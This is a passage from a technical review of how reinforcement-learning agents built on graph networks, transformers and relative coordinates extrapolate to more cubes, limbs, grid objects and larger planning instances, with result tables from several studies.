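A cube five centimetres away gives the same score whether the scene has three cubes or thirty, and more distant cubes need not change the minimum. Here $z$ is any single input or output of the skill, and the network chooses $m$ and $o$ at every step. With $m=1$ and $o=0$, the skill acts as before. Adding an offset to the goal makes the skill detour around a stack. With $m=0$, the network replaces $z$ altogether, which it must do to put a cube on a tower because the frozen skill never lets go of a cube.

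Only the selection and correction networks train on scenes with several cubes, and they do so for 500 million steps. The robot is a gantry, meaning a gripper that hangs from a frame and moves along three axes. The table shows success on the whole task for six arrangements, averaged over three training runs.

| Arrangement | Most cubes in training | 10 cubes | 20 cubes | 30 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
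| Line | 6 | 100% | 93% | 90% |
| Square | 9 | 97% | 85% | 55% |
| Stacks of three | 7 | 98% | 95% | 48% |
| Wall | 8 | 93% | 67% | 38% |
| Pyramid | 6 | 90% | 35% | 8% |
| Stacks of six | 7 | 100% | 13% | 0% |

For stacks of three, the success rate stayed at or above 92% with up to twenty cubes, almost three times the training maximum of seven. Stacks of six also required a new arrangement, because seven cubes make only one full stack and the base of another, so the agent never put a cube on a second stack in training. It nevertheless built the second stack up to five cubes high and completed at least 97% of episodes with up to eleven cubes. With more cubes, the stacks began to topple.

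An episode counts as a success as soon as every cube is in place, even if the gripper still holds the last one. In runs with twenty cubes in stacks of three, the share of episodes with every cube in place fell from 81% before a script opened the gripper to 73% two seconds after.

Results were much weaker on a simulated Panda, a common jointed robot arm. With its gripper, whole-task success on stacks of three was 75% with six cubes and 37% with ten, after training with up to seven. Pyramids and walls of six cubes succeeded in only 22% and 5% of episodes. Mattes and colleagues suspect that the bulky arm knocks neighbouring cubes out of place. The 75% equals Li and colleagues' result with six cubes, which was for a less stable structure, a single tower six cubes high. Much of the lead that Mattes and colleagues' method had over earlier work when tested on the gantry may therefore be due to the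 robot. When the Panda instead pushed cubes into a line with a rounded tip, success was 62% with twenty cubes after training on at most nine.

### Why extra cubes make the task harder

Each extra cube has to be placed and can also be knocked over. Mattes and colleagues measured both effects for stacks of three. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt places the selected cube, and $\lambda$ the average number of placed cubes that the attempt knocks off their goals. The number of cubes in place grows by $p-\lambda$ per attempt on average, so the robot needs about $1/(p-\lambda)$ attempts per cube.

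| Cubes in the scene | Chance of placing the selected cube ($p$) | Placed cubes knocked off per attempt ($\lambda$) | Attempts needed per cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 9.1 |

The robot places the selected cube almost as reliably among thirty cubes as among three, but it knocks off almost four times as many cubes per attempt. An attempt takes about 2.3 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds per cube, so the robot has time for eight to nine attempts per cube. With thirty cubes it needs slightly more than that, which fits its 48% success rate. Tripling the time limit raised success to 67%. The most cubes it had in place at once averaged 26.8 of the thirty.

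A version of the agent trained with up to ten cubes completed 93% of ten-cube pyramids but only 19% of twenty-cube ones. On the twenty-cube pyramids, it knocked off about as many cubes as it placed, averaging 0.64 and 0.63 per attempt.

The nearest cube was closer than any in the training scenes in at most 0.14% of attempts, so the failures at thirty cubes don't look like the result of unfamiliar input. The method turns a task with many objects into a long series of one-object tasks, and small losses accumulate over the series. The local view may still have been unfamiliar in other ways, since distance to the nearest cube is only one feature of a scene.

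### Reading the whole scene or one cube at a time

Mattes and colleagues trained ten alternatives with the same budget, including an entity transformer that receives every cube and every goal at once. In earlier work it had learned to push three objects from images and extrapolated to six, but here it had to learn to grasp and stack. The table shows whole-task success for stacks of three, after training with one to seven cubes.

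| Method | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes | 6 cubes | 20 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAVE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| WAVE, input correction fixed for the episode | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% | 8% |
| Frozen skill alone | 97% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Entity transformer | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Entity transformer trained to imitate the skill | 94% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Local view without the skill | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

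On the line, the entity transformer succeeded 20% of the time with one cube and never with more. Training it to imitate the skill first raised its success rate to 82% with one cube and 37% with three, but it still failed with six.

The transformer failed on its training tasks, so its results don't test extrapolation. Mattes and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the failure. They kept the settings from the transformer's original study, which may not suit a task with grasping. Its success at stacking with one cube ranged from 0% to 90% across three runs, a sign that training was unstable. Li and colleagues' graph network, which also took the whole scene as input, learned to stack six cubes under a schedule that added them one at a time, while this transformer trained on a random mixture of one to seven cubes.

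The last row of the table gives another reason to doubt that the transformer did worse than WAVE because it reads the whole scene. A policy with the local view but without the pretrained skill never completed an episode, even with one cube, so it did worse than the transformer. The skill must therefore account for much of the gap between WAVE and the transformer. The transformer learned some of the skill's behaviour by imitation, but it still had to learn on its own which cube to handle next.

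WAVE relies heavily on object structure. It scores all candidate cubes with one shared function and uses another to compare the other cubes with the selected one. In graph-network terms, its local view is one round of message passing from the other cubes to the selected one, aggregated by taking the minimum. WAVE's success is therefore not evidence for flat encoders. At most, it counts against networks that relate all the cubes at once, and the theory of pooling and softmax gives some reason to expect those networks to struggle in large scenes. The experiment does not test this directly, because Mattes and colleagues never tried self-attention among all the cubes within their own method.

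They replaced the minimum with two other ways of combining the scores. The table gives average success over all cube counts beyond those in training.

| Pooling | Stacks of three | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 82% | 47% |
| Mean | 55% | 47% |
| Attention | 64% | 66% |

The minimum did best on stacks, where the nearest obstacle matters most, but attention did best on pyramids. In a pyramid, a cube rests on two others, so the nearest neighbour alone may not be enough to determine whether the cube can be placed. As Mambelli and colleagues also found, how a network combines information about objects can affect extrapolation as much as dividing the scene into objects does.

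The strongest evidence on extrapolation comes from the version of WAVE with a fixed input correction, which chooses its changes to the skill's input at the first step and keeps them for the whole episode. Its skill, selection method and local view are the same as in the full method. It learned the training tasks nearly as well, completing at least 83% of stacking episodes at every number of cubes used in training, but fell to 60% with ten cubes and 8% with twenty. Both versions divide the scene into objects in the same way, but only the full method can change the skill's input as cubes pile up around the one being moved.

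## Does it matter which entities the graph connects?

Most of the graph networks that stack cubes or build with blocks connect every object to every other, and the construction agent of Bapst and colleagues did worse when they removed edges. These experiments don't separate two claims. The first is that an agent benefits from dividing its input into entities and applying the same weights to each, and the second is that it benefits further when a designer chooses the edges so that messages travel only between entities that affect each other.

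If edges based on knowledge of the task help anywhere, they should help with robot bodies, where the right graph seems obvious. A knee joins a thigh to a shin, for example, but no joint connects that shin directly to the other leg.

### A graph with the shape of the body

*NerveNet* (Wang, 2017), a master's thesis that became a conference paper in 2018, trained simulated robots using a policy network shaped like the robot's body. According to *Snowflake* (2021), a later attempt to scale such networks to larger bodies, the nodes represent joints and the edges represent the body parts between them.

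1. **Input.** A small network turns each joint's own measurements, such as its angle and speed, into a vector. An extra root node receives information about the whole robot.
2. **Messages.** Neighbouring nodes exchange messages for several rounds. Each node averages what it receives and updates its vector.
3. **Output.** Each node that has a motor computes the command for that motor from its own vector.

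On eight standard tasks, each with one fixed body, an MLP usually learned best and NerveNet roughly matched it. The graph helped when the body changed. Wang built centipedes from repeated segments with two legs each, trained the networks on a six-legged centipede and tested them on longer ones without further training. To fit an MLP to a longer body, he copied its weights into a larger network and set the new weights to zero. The table shows average reward.

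| Legs in the test | MLP with copied weights | MLP with shared weights | TreeNet | NerveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 | 236 | 321 | 1,675 |
| 10 | −42 | 19 | 45 | 941 |
| 20 | 10 | 14 | −234 | 199 |
| 40 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 98 |

The MLP did well on the training body, with a reward of 2,793 against NerveNet's 2,507, so its failure on longer bodies is a failure to extrapolate. Few of the flat baselines in block stacking did well enough in training to show such a failure. The MLP's failure was predictable, because the zero weights keep it from using the extra legs. NerveNet's reward also falls steeply as the body gets longer, and at forty legs it is 96% lower than in training.

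The two middle columns help to locate the cause. The MLP with shared weights uses one set of weights for all joints of the same type, such as all left hips, but passes no messages along the body. It did little better than the MLP with copied weights except on eight legs, so sharing weights is not enough. TreeNet replaces the body's graph with one that connects every node to a central node. It did much worse than NerveNet, and Wang concluded that the physical graph matters. But TreeNet also computes the motor commands from the central node's vector, whereas NerveNet computes each command at its own joint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edges.

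NerveNet's performance also depended on which body it trained with. With eight legs, it covered a distance of 147 after training on four legs and 10,613 after training on six. A four-legged centipede has only two segments, so neither has a neighbour on both sides, as the middle segments of every longer body do. Matching the graph to the body does not help a node whose surroundings never occurred in training, a problem that Yehudai and colleagues describe theoretically.

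Finally, Wang trained a single NerveNet and a single MLP on five two-dimensional walkers at once, including a hopper, an ostrich and a horse. On average, NerveNet earned 102% of the reward it earned when trained on each body separately, while the MLP earned 59%.

### One module for every limb

*One Policy to Control Them All* (Huang, Mordatch and Pathak, 2020) took weight sharing further. In its design, called shared modular policies, each node is a limb and each edge is the joint between two limbs. The same small module controls every limb of every robot, and it receives only that limb's sensor readings $s_k$ and messages from the adjoining limbs, sent as 32-number vectors.

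The messages travel in two passes. In the upward pass, which starts at the feet, each limb $k$ combines its readings with the messages from the limbs below it, its children $i$, and sends the result to its parent $p(k)$, the next limb towards the torso. In the downward pass, the torso starts and each limb outputs its torque $a_k$ along with messages for its children:

$$m_{k\to p(k)}=\pi_1\big(s_k,\{m_{i\to k}\}\big)\qquad a_k,\;m_{k\to i}=\pi_2\big(m_{k\to p(k)},\,m_{p(k)\to k}\big)$$

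Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two halves of the module. Huang and colleagues created families of bodies by removing limbs from a standard walker, humanoid or cheetah. For each family, they trained one policy on 80% of the variants and tested it on the rest.

The policy that passed messages in both directions learned all the families and earned high rewards on the unseen variants. Policies that passed messages in only one direction did clearly worse. They controlled walkers with four to seven limbs to some extent but learned nothing useful for those with two or three, which have to hop instead of walk. The right action for a limb depends on the kind of body it belongs to, which can be determined only with information from all the other limbs.

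An MLP with padded inputs failed on every family, although it also received the number of limbs and a code identifying the body. It could learn one body at a time, reaching a reward of 3,593 on a single walker, compared with 3,215 for the modular policy. The experiment therefore shows that the modular design makes it possible to learn many bodies together. It doesn't show how a competent flat policy would generalise, because Huang and colleagues report results on unseen bodies only for the modular policies.

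Most of the unseen bodies also have limb counts between those of the training bodies. In the version of the benchmark that later researchers used, the policy trains on walkers with two, four, five and seven limbs and is tested on walkers with three and six. This tests new arrangements of familiar limbs, whereas Wang's centipedes test extrapolation to limb counts outside the training range.

### Removing the body from the graph

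Both designs assume that the graph's edges should match the body's physical connections. *My Body is a Cage* (Kurin et al., 2020) tested this assumption by changing only the edges in each network. It replaced the body's graph with a star, in which every limb connects directly to the torso, or with a line, in which the limbs form a chain regardless of how they are physically connected.

With shared modular policies, the star graph did as well as the graph of the true body, and the line graph did worse. When NerveNet was trained on the five walkers, all the graphs gave similar results, with the star marginally ahead. A fully connected version of NerveNet learned more slowly at first. NerveNet averages the messages each node receives, and Kurin and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard to distinguish the senders when a node is connected to all the others.

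The star result also casts doubt on Wang's interpretation of TreeNet. TreeNet and the star graph both connect every node to a centre, but the star agents kept a separate output for each limb and performed no worse. TreeNet's weakness may therefore come from its output rather than its missing edges, though the two experiments used different bodies and tests.

Kurin and colleagues explain their results by the distance messages must travel. A walker with seven limbs has a torso and two legs of three limbs each. Information from one foot must pass up three joints and down three more to reach the other, and at every step a small network compresses it into a fixed-size vector along with the limb's other information. Some of it gets lost, and training has difficulty assigning credit across so many steps. In a star the same message needs two steps. A line can put a limb six steps from the torso,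 whereas in the body none is more than three steps away, and they suggest that these longer distances may be why the line did worse. Any benefit of knowing the body's shape could then be real but smaller than the harm from sending messages along it.

Their own agent, Amorpheus, is a transformer with one entity per limb and three layers of self-attention, so information can pass between any two limbs in one step. A small decoder computes each limb's torque. Kurin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate also improved the modular policies, so they used it for both those policies and Amorpheus. Amorpheus still learned faster and reached higher rewards on the training bodies. It also trained without trouble on cheetahs together with other robots, a combination that Huang and colleagues had avoided because it made training unstable.

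On unseen bodies the results are less decisive. The table shows the mean reward over three training runs, with the standard error in brackets.

| Unseen body | Amorpheus | Shared modular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 3 limbs | 666 (134) | 176 (157) |
| Walker, 6 limbs | 1,171 (833) | 729 (136) |
| Humanoid, 7 limbs | 2,821 (1,340) | 2,158 (785) |
| Humanoid, 8 limbs | 2,717 (625) | 328 (126) |
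| Cheetah, 3 limbs | 475 (74) | 156 (33) |
| Cheetah, 5 limbs | 3,418 (307) | 3,821 (302) |
| Cheetah, 6 limbs | 5,082 (391) | 6,019 (507) |

The transformer has a higher mean than the modular policy on five of the seven bodies, but only three of those leads are large compared with the errors. The modular policy is ahead on the two larger cheetahs, but with three runs those differences could be due to chance. Kurin and colleagues describe these results as initial and suspect that generalisation is unstable for both methods.

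A network that ignores the body graph still receives information about the body, because each limb's input includes its type, such as hip or shoulder, its horizontal position relative to the torso, and the range of its joint. The network can use these inputs to infer which limbs belong together. In the first attention layer of a trained walker, the limbs attended most to an upper leg when that leg was close to the ground, and the pattern repeated with the gait. The experiment therefore shows that edges along the body add little once the nodes describe it, but not that an agent can do without that description.

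Other researchers tried to keep the body's structure without its long paths. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the body's graph with a hierarchical one, because the best graph for passing messages need not match the graph of the input. From 2022 onwards, several designs restored the body's structure to transformers, either by adding each limb's place in the body to its input or by letting limbs attend only to their neighbours. Adding each limb's place should avoid the problem that Kurin and colleagues describe, because every limb is still one step from every other. Restricting attention to neighbours brings part of that problem back.

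### Choosing relations on a grid

In a graph of a robot, every edge means that two parts touch. A graph can also have several kinds of edge, each with its own weights. Jiang and colleagues used this in Grid-to-Graph, which turns every cell of a grid world into a node and links the cells by fourteen relations. Eight link a cell to its immediate neighbour in a particular direction. Four hold at any distance and mark one cell as left of, right of, above or below another. One of the last two links cells that are adjacent in any direction, and the other links cells that share a row or column.

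The network updates the vector $x_a$ of each cell as follows:

$$x'_a=\sigma\Big(W_0x_a+\sum_{r}\frac{1}{|N_a^r|}\sum_{b\in N_a^r}W_r\,x_b\Big)$$

$N_a^r$ is the set of cells that stand in relation $r$ to cell $a$, $W_r$ is the weight matrix for that relation, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. With only the eight neighbour relations, this is essentially an ordinary convolutional layer. The other relations let a cell receive information from across the grid in one step, as attention does, but the designer fixes the links in advance.

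Jiang and colleagues compared the agent with a convolutional network of the same size and with a Neural Logic Machine, a network that imitates logical rules. They did not compare it with an attention agent. The Neural Logic Machine receives the same relations, but as input data instead of as paths for messages. In the main test, the agent must find the gaps in rivers of lava to reach a goal. All agents trained on levels with two rivers. The table shows the average return over five training runs.

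| Agent | 2 rivers (training) | 1 river | 3 rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| Neural Logic Machine | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.918 |
| Grid-to-Graph | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.942 |

All three had mastered the training levels, so the difference with three rivers is a difference in extrapolation. The convolutional network lost 17.5% of its return and Grid-to-Graph lost 1.7%.

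Something other than the edges could still be the cause. After its convolutions, the image network joins all cells into one long vector and feeds it to dense layers with separate weights for every position on the grid. Grid-to-Graph takes the maximum of each feature over all cells, so it never uses absolute positions. Jiang and colleagues name this and the long-distance relations as possible reasons for its advantage. To separate the two, they removed relations from the agent on five miniature Atari games. Adding the long-distance and auxiliary relations to the neighbour relations improved results on three games and harmed none, whereas removing the neighbour relations made the agent worse on almost all five. These are training results, so they show which relations help an agent learn, but not which ones helped it cross the third river.

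A second task shows the effect of edges more clearly. The agent must defeat a monster from a particular team, using facts that change every episode about which team each monster belongs to and which weapons defeat which kinds of monster. When Jiang and colleagues linked each weapon directly to the monsters it defeats, both relational agents, Grid-to-Graph and the Neural Logic Machine, won 93% of games. When the agent had to combine several facts to find the right weapon, Grid-to-Graph won 86% and the Neural Logic Machine 21%. On a larger map than in training, where there is more room to dodge, they won 97% and 20%. Both agents had the same facts, so the benefit came from passing messages along the relations, and it appeared only when the agent had to combine facts.

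Edges can also give an agent wrong or incomplete knowledge. One version of the lava task removed the gaps, leaving a pair of portals as the only way across. Jiang and colleagues rewired the graph at test time so that each portal's edges led to the other side. The new graph was accurate but of little use to agents that had never trained with such edges. Grid-to-Graph earned a return of 0.096 and the Neural Logic Machine 0.158, compared with 0.040 for the convolutional network, which had no information about the portals.

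### Relative coordinates without edges

The relations in Grid-to-Graph are a coarse form of relative position. Derstroff and colleagues leave out designed edges and supply exact positions relative to an anchor object in the input. Where the anchor has a heading, they also rotate the scene to match it. Nothing about the relations between other objects gets lost, because the anchor's position $p_\psi$ cancels:

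$$(p_i-p_\psi)-(p_j-p_\psi)=p_i-p_j$$

A transformer can therefore recover the displacement between any two objects. In their game of tag, they trained both an MLP and a transformer, which separates the effect of the coordinates from that of the network. The table shows how often each agent caught its target in 500 steps, with the same five distractors as in training.

| Coordinates | MLP | Transformer |
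|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Relative to the player | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Relative to the target | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| Relative to a fixed landmark | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With the player as anchor, an MLP with no shared weights and no attention caught almost as many targets as the transformer. Nearly all of the gain in this game came from the coordinates. The transformer was needed only for scenes with more objects, because the MLP's input has nine places and cannot fit a scene with ten distractors. The transformer also made the agent less sensitive to whether the player or the target was the anchor.

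Coordinates relative to the player probably work better because they directly give the agent what its decision depends on, the direction and distance from the player to the target. An agent with absolute coordinates must compute these itself, including a rotation by the player's heading, which involves multiplication that ReLU networks can only approximate. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of benefit when they put the gravity term on the edges of their graph. Immunity to shifts of the whole scene cannot explain the player's advantage, because coordinates relative to a fixed landmark are equally immune but did no better than absolute ones, as the landmark row shows.

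The transformer's higher overall score in Atari depends on a few games. With relative coordinates, the MLP had the higher mean on eight of the 13 games, the transformer had the higher mean on four, and they tied on one. Many of the differences are small. In Pong, relative coordinates lowered the transformer's score from 18 to 13, and Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the game is harder without absolute positions.

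In table football, the MLP received joint positions instead of a list of objects, so only the comparison between the two transformers isolates the effect of the coordinates.

### What each comparison isolates

The experiments change different parts of the agent, and not all of them measure generalisation.

| Comparison | What changes | Outcome | Unseen cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with shared or separate weights (Wang) | Shared weights | Little gain beyond eight legs | Yes |
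| TreeNet or NerveNet (Wang) | Edges and output | NerveNet much better | Yes |
| Body, star or line (Kurin and colleagues) | Edges | Body no better than star | No |
| Amorpheus or modular policy (Kurin and colleagues) | Edges, attention and other parts | Amorpheus ahead on five of seven bodies | Yes |
| More or fewer relations (Jiang and colleagues) | Edges | More relations help on three of five games | No |
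| Absolute or relative input (Derstroff and colleagues) | Coordinates | Large gain if the anchor matters to the task | Yes |

The evidence is cleanest for coordinates, because Derstroff and colleagues changed nothing else and tested on altered games. Shared weights let a network accept a new body, but Wang's centipedes also needed communication between the joints. The two comparisons that change only the edges both measure performance during training. A graph that does not help an agent learn might still help it on a body it has never seen, since many policies can fit the training bodies and the edges influence which one the agent learns. Researchers could test this with Kurin and colleagues' existing benchmark by training the modular policy on the same walkers with the body graph and with the star, then comparing the two on the walkers with three and six limbs.

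## Planning and optimisation problems that are already graphs

Some planning and optimisation problems already specify the relations between their objects. A planning problem lists objects and the facts that hold among them, and a mobile phone network consists of cells and the borders between them. To turn a robot or a grid into a graph, by contrast, a designer has to decide which entities to connect. Problems with stated relations involve no perception errors and leave little doubt about which edges the graph should have, and a short program can generate hundreds of larger test instances.

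### How a planning state becomes a graph

In classical planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a known state to a goal, using rules that state exactly what each action does. A domain contains the rules and the types of statement, and each of its instances specifies the objects, the starting state and the goal. Blocks world is a domain whose instances may have three blocks or three hundred. A general policy solves every instance of a domain, so learning one from small instances requires count extrapolation and usually length extrapolation.

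Suppose block A is on block B, blocks B and C are on the table, and the goal is to put B on C. The state is the set of all true statements about the blocks, such as "A is on B". The designer adds the goal as a special type of statement.

| Statement | Blocks that receive a message from it |
|---|---|
| A is on B | A, B |
| B is on the table | B |
| C is on the table | C |
| A is clear (nothing is on it) | A |
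| C is clear | C |
| Goal: B is on C | B, C |

*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) presents a graph network that reads such a list directly. Each block has a vector that initially contains only zeros and random numbers.

1. For each statement, a small MLP reads the vectors of the blocks in it, in order, and returns a message for each of them. Every type of statement has its own MLP, so all "on" statements share the same weights.
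2. Each block combines its messages, either by adding them or by taking a smooth version of the maximum, and updates its vector as in any graph network.

After one round, B's vector can record that another block is on top of it. In the second round, this information can reach C through the goal statement. The network runs 30 rounds, using the same weights in each, then pools the blocks' vectors and converts the result into an estimate of how many steps remain.

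In the example, the right answer is four steps: pick up A, put it down, pick up B and put it on C. When the gripper is empty and B and C stand in separate stacks, the shortest plan takes two steps to move B and two more for every block above B or C. To choose an action, the agent applies the network to each state it could reach in one step and moves to the one with the lowest predicted number of steps, so the network doesn't need a fixed list of actions.

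### Solving larger instances than in training

Ståhlberg and colleagues trained this network on 11 simplified tasks by supervised learning. A search algorithm computed the true distance to the goal for up to 40,000 states, and the network learned to predict it. Each task had a single goal statement, such as that one particular block is on another. Blocks-world instances had 2 to 9 blocks in training and 12 to 17 in testing. In Visitall, where a robot must reach a place on a map, training instances had at most 102 objects and test instances had 171 to 326.

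With maximum pooling, the networks solved all 306 test instances, 300 of them with a shortest plan. With sum pooling, they solved 270, 242 of them with a shortest plan. Xu and colleagues' result on shortest paths gives one reason to expect this difference, since finding a distance involves taking a minimum. The scores for each task come from the best of five training runs, the run with the lowest error on instances somewhat larger than those used in training. This favours networks that extrapolate, so a typical run might do worse.

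Reinforcement learning can find general policies without labelled distances. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, describe experiments that first appeared at a conference in 2023. A graph network compares every object's vector before and after each possible move, and gives each move a probability. A second output estimates the remaining cost $V(s)$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, training computes

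$$\delta=1+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

The 1 is the cost of the step. If $\delta$ is positive, the move turned out worse than expected, and training lowers its probability.

The researchers listed every reachable state of each small instance and trained the agent on states drawn at random from the list, so it often practised close to the goal. The agent therefore avoided much of the difficulty that Li and colleagues' robot faced when it had to stack six cubes by trial and error. Letting the agent practise over longer sequences of moves made the results worse.

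The table shows results for a version of the algorithm that considers every possible move in each update. In the test, the agent took the most probable move that did not lead back to a state it had already visited.

| Domain | Training instances | Test instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Gripper: carry balls to another room | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
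| Miconic: run a lift | Up to 8 floors and 5 passengers | Up to 59 floors and 29 passengers | 30 of 30 |
| Visitall: visit the cells of a grid | Up to 9 cells | 16–100 cells | 24 of 24 |
| Reward: collect items among obstacles | Grids 3–10 cells wide | Grids 15–25 cells wide | 12 of 15 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | Up to 4 nuts and 6 spanners | Up to 12 nuts and 24 spanners | 15 of 22 |
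| Logistics: deliver packages by truck and plane | Small instances | Larger ones, up to 6 packages | 8 of 22 |

Over all ten domains, the agents solved 193 of 220 instances. They failed in Reward because the nearest item can be more than 30 steps away, too far for the network's 30 rounds to reach. In Spanner, the agent has to pick up enough spanners on its way along a corridor, and it can no longer finish if it leaves too many behind. The network could in principle represent a correct policy for this, but training did not find one. When the researchers replaced the learned estimate of remaining cost with exact values from a table, the agent solved every test instance. They concluded that the original training had included too few states in which the agent could no longer finish.

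In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) returned to supervised learning and changed what the network predicts. An agent that compares successor states must run its network on all of them, and larger instances have more of them. Müller and colleagues add each available action to the graph as an extra object, with a statement that links it to the objects it involves. In a single pass, the network then estimates each action's Q-value, which is the cost of a plan that begins with that action. This was 4 to 18 times faster on average, depending on how the state was converted to a graph.

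At first the faster policies were much worse. The planner that served as teacher supplied the cost of the action it had chosen, but nothing about the alternatives. The network learned the teacher's values to within about half a step on average and gave the other actions almost the same values, so its choices were close to random. Müller and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\Omega=\sum_{a\neq a^*}\max\{0,\;h^*(s)+1-Q(s,a)\}$$

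Here $a^*$ is the teacher's action and $h^*(s)$ is the length of the shortest plan from $s$, if every action costs 1. The penalty is zero once every other action has a value at least one step higher than the true cost of the teacher's action. A second version raises this threshold for any action that a standard planning heuristic proves to be worse than the threshold implies.

The next table compares policies that use the same graph network and learned from the same plans. It shows the largest number of objects each policy reached before its success rate fell below 30%. The tests stopped at 100 objects. The last column uses the second version of the penalty.

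| Domain | Objects in training | Successor states | Q-values | Q-values with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 55 |
| Floortile | 7–18 | 8 | 8 | 62 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 46 | 100 |
| Logistics | 6–40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |

The network structure is the same in all three columns, so the differences come from the training signal and the quantity the network predicts. In blocks world, plain Q-values failed even at sizes that were in the training data.

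How statements become edges also mattered. A simpler encoding draws an edge between any two objects that appear in the same statement, and another adds a node for every statement. When the networks learned to value successor states, these two encodings reached 14 and 37 objects respectively in blocks world, compared with 52 for the network of Ståhlberg and colleagues. With Q-values and the penalty, all three reached between 50 and 55. In Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, they still differed, reaching 46, 61 and 100 respectively.

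On seven domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, the best Q-value policies solved 59.7% of instances within a minute each. Policies that compare successor states solved 27.0%, and LAMA-first, a well-known search-based planner that needs no training, solved 54.9%. But LAMA-first was well ahead in Rovers, with 57.8% against 37.8%, and in Satellite.

The three planning studies show that graph networks can extrapolate a long way when relations are given exactly. None of the studies trained a flat encoder, such as a padded MLP, so they don't measure how much better graph networks are. A flat encoder would need a separate input for every statement that might be true, and "x is on y" alone gives 72 possible statements for nine blocks and 272 for seventeen.

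### What a graph network cannot distinguish

Ståhlberg and colleagues' 2021 networks solved all but six instances with a shortest plan, and all six were in Rovers. The researchers had predicted trouble there from a 2020 theorem by Barceló and colleagues that relates graph networks to a limited form of logic.

Logical formulas use variables to refer to objects. The logic called $C_2$ allows only two variables, $x$ and $y$, but a formula may reuse them and may count, as in "there are at least three $y$ such that…". With reuse, two variables are enough to describe long paths. If $P_0(x)$ means that $x$ is the target, then

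$$P_k(x)=\exists y\,\big(E(x,y)\wedge P_{k-1}(y)\big)$$

means that a path of $k$ edges leads from $x$ to the target. Message passing follows the same pattern. In each round, a node reads what its neighbours have collected, but it does not learn how the neighbours are related to one another.

If no formula in $C_2$ separates two states, a standard graph network gives both the same output whatever its weights are, so more training data or wider layers would not help. For example, it gives the same output for a ring of six nodes and two separate rings of three, since every node in both has two neighbours. Only the second contains three nodes that are all connected to each other, and detecting this requires three variables, while $C_2$ allows two.

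Ståhlberg and colleagues isolated the problem with a small domain called Vacuum, where several robots can clean a dirty spot and the closest one should do it. In one version, each robot has its own map of which places are connected. The distance from robot $r$ to the dirt then follows

$$P_k(r,x)=\exists y\,\big(\text{Adjacent}(r,x,y)\wedge P_{k-1}(r,y)\big)$$

which needs $r$, $x$ and $y$ at once. The network has a vector for every robot and every place but none for a pair of robot and place. The vector of a place can record that some robot could reach the dirt from there, but with many robots it cannot keep track of which. The network found shortest plans for 1 of 20 test problems, and for 4 of 20 when there were at most five robots. When all robots shared a map, two variables were enough, and it found shortest plans for all 20.

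Random numbers in the starting vectors can in theory let a graph network exceed the limit, because they give otherwise identical objects different vectors. The 2021 network used them and still failed on Vacuum. The problem resembles the two-key version of Box-World, where Clift and colleagues improved on ordinary attention by letting their network relate three entities at a time.

### When the best policy is not general

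In Logistics, the limit prevents a general policy rather than just making plans longer. Trucks carry packages within a city and planes carry them between cities. To decide whether to unload a package, the agent needs to know whether its vehicle is already in the destination city. A city's vector can record that a vehicle with an undelivered package is there and that the city is some package's destination. When several packages are in transit, it cannot record whether both facts are about the same package.

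The reinforcement-learning agents solved between 8 and 17 of 22 test instances, depending on the algorithm, and mostly by wandering. Their plans were more than 60 times as long as the shortest ones. Ståhlberg and colleagues then added the missing fact about each package to the input. With this change, the agent solved 91% of instances, with plans about 4.5 times the shortest length.

The rest of the difficulty came from the objective. Finding a shortest plan in Logistics is NP-hard, so no fast method can always find one unless P = NP, and that includes a graph network with a fixed number of rounds. A policy that always reaches the goal by a longer route is much simpler. In blocks world, for example, an agent can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. But standard reinforcement learning minimises the number of steps, which on small instances favours shortcuts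 that no simple rule can reproduce on large ones.

Ståhlberg and colleagues therefore trained the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without looping. With the extra statements and this objective, it solved all 22 Logistics instances, with plans only 11% longer than the shortest ones. They expected the same remedies to work in Grid, a domain of keys and locked doors, but could not generate suitable training instances. Both remedies require a person to work out what is missing, much as Xu and colleagues had to supply the gravity term.

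Blocks world is a surprising exception. Finding shortest plans is NP-hard there too, yet the learned policy solved every test instance. On the instances with several towers for which a conventional planner could find the optimum, the policy's plans took 450 steps in total, compared with the optimal 448. For the largest instances, nobody knows how close to optimal the policy's plans were.

Results from Müller and colleagues complicate the account of Logistics. Their Q-value policies solved on average at least 85% of Logistics instances of each size up to 100 objects, without added statements about cities. Müller and colleagues did not investigate why. The extra action objects, which connect a vehicle to the places it can go, may supply part of the missing information, or the instances they used may have been easier.

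### Large graphs and unseen graphs

In optimisation problems, the agent chooses parts of a graph, such as the next city on a tour. A graph network may beat an MLP on a large graph when both train on that graph, and it may also work on graphs unlike those it trained on. Experiments often show one of these advantages without testing the other.

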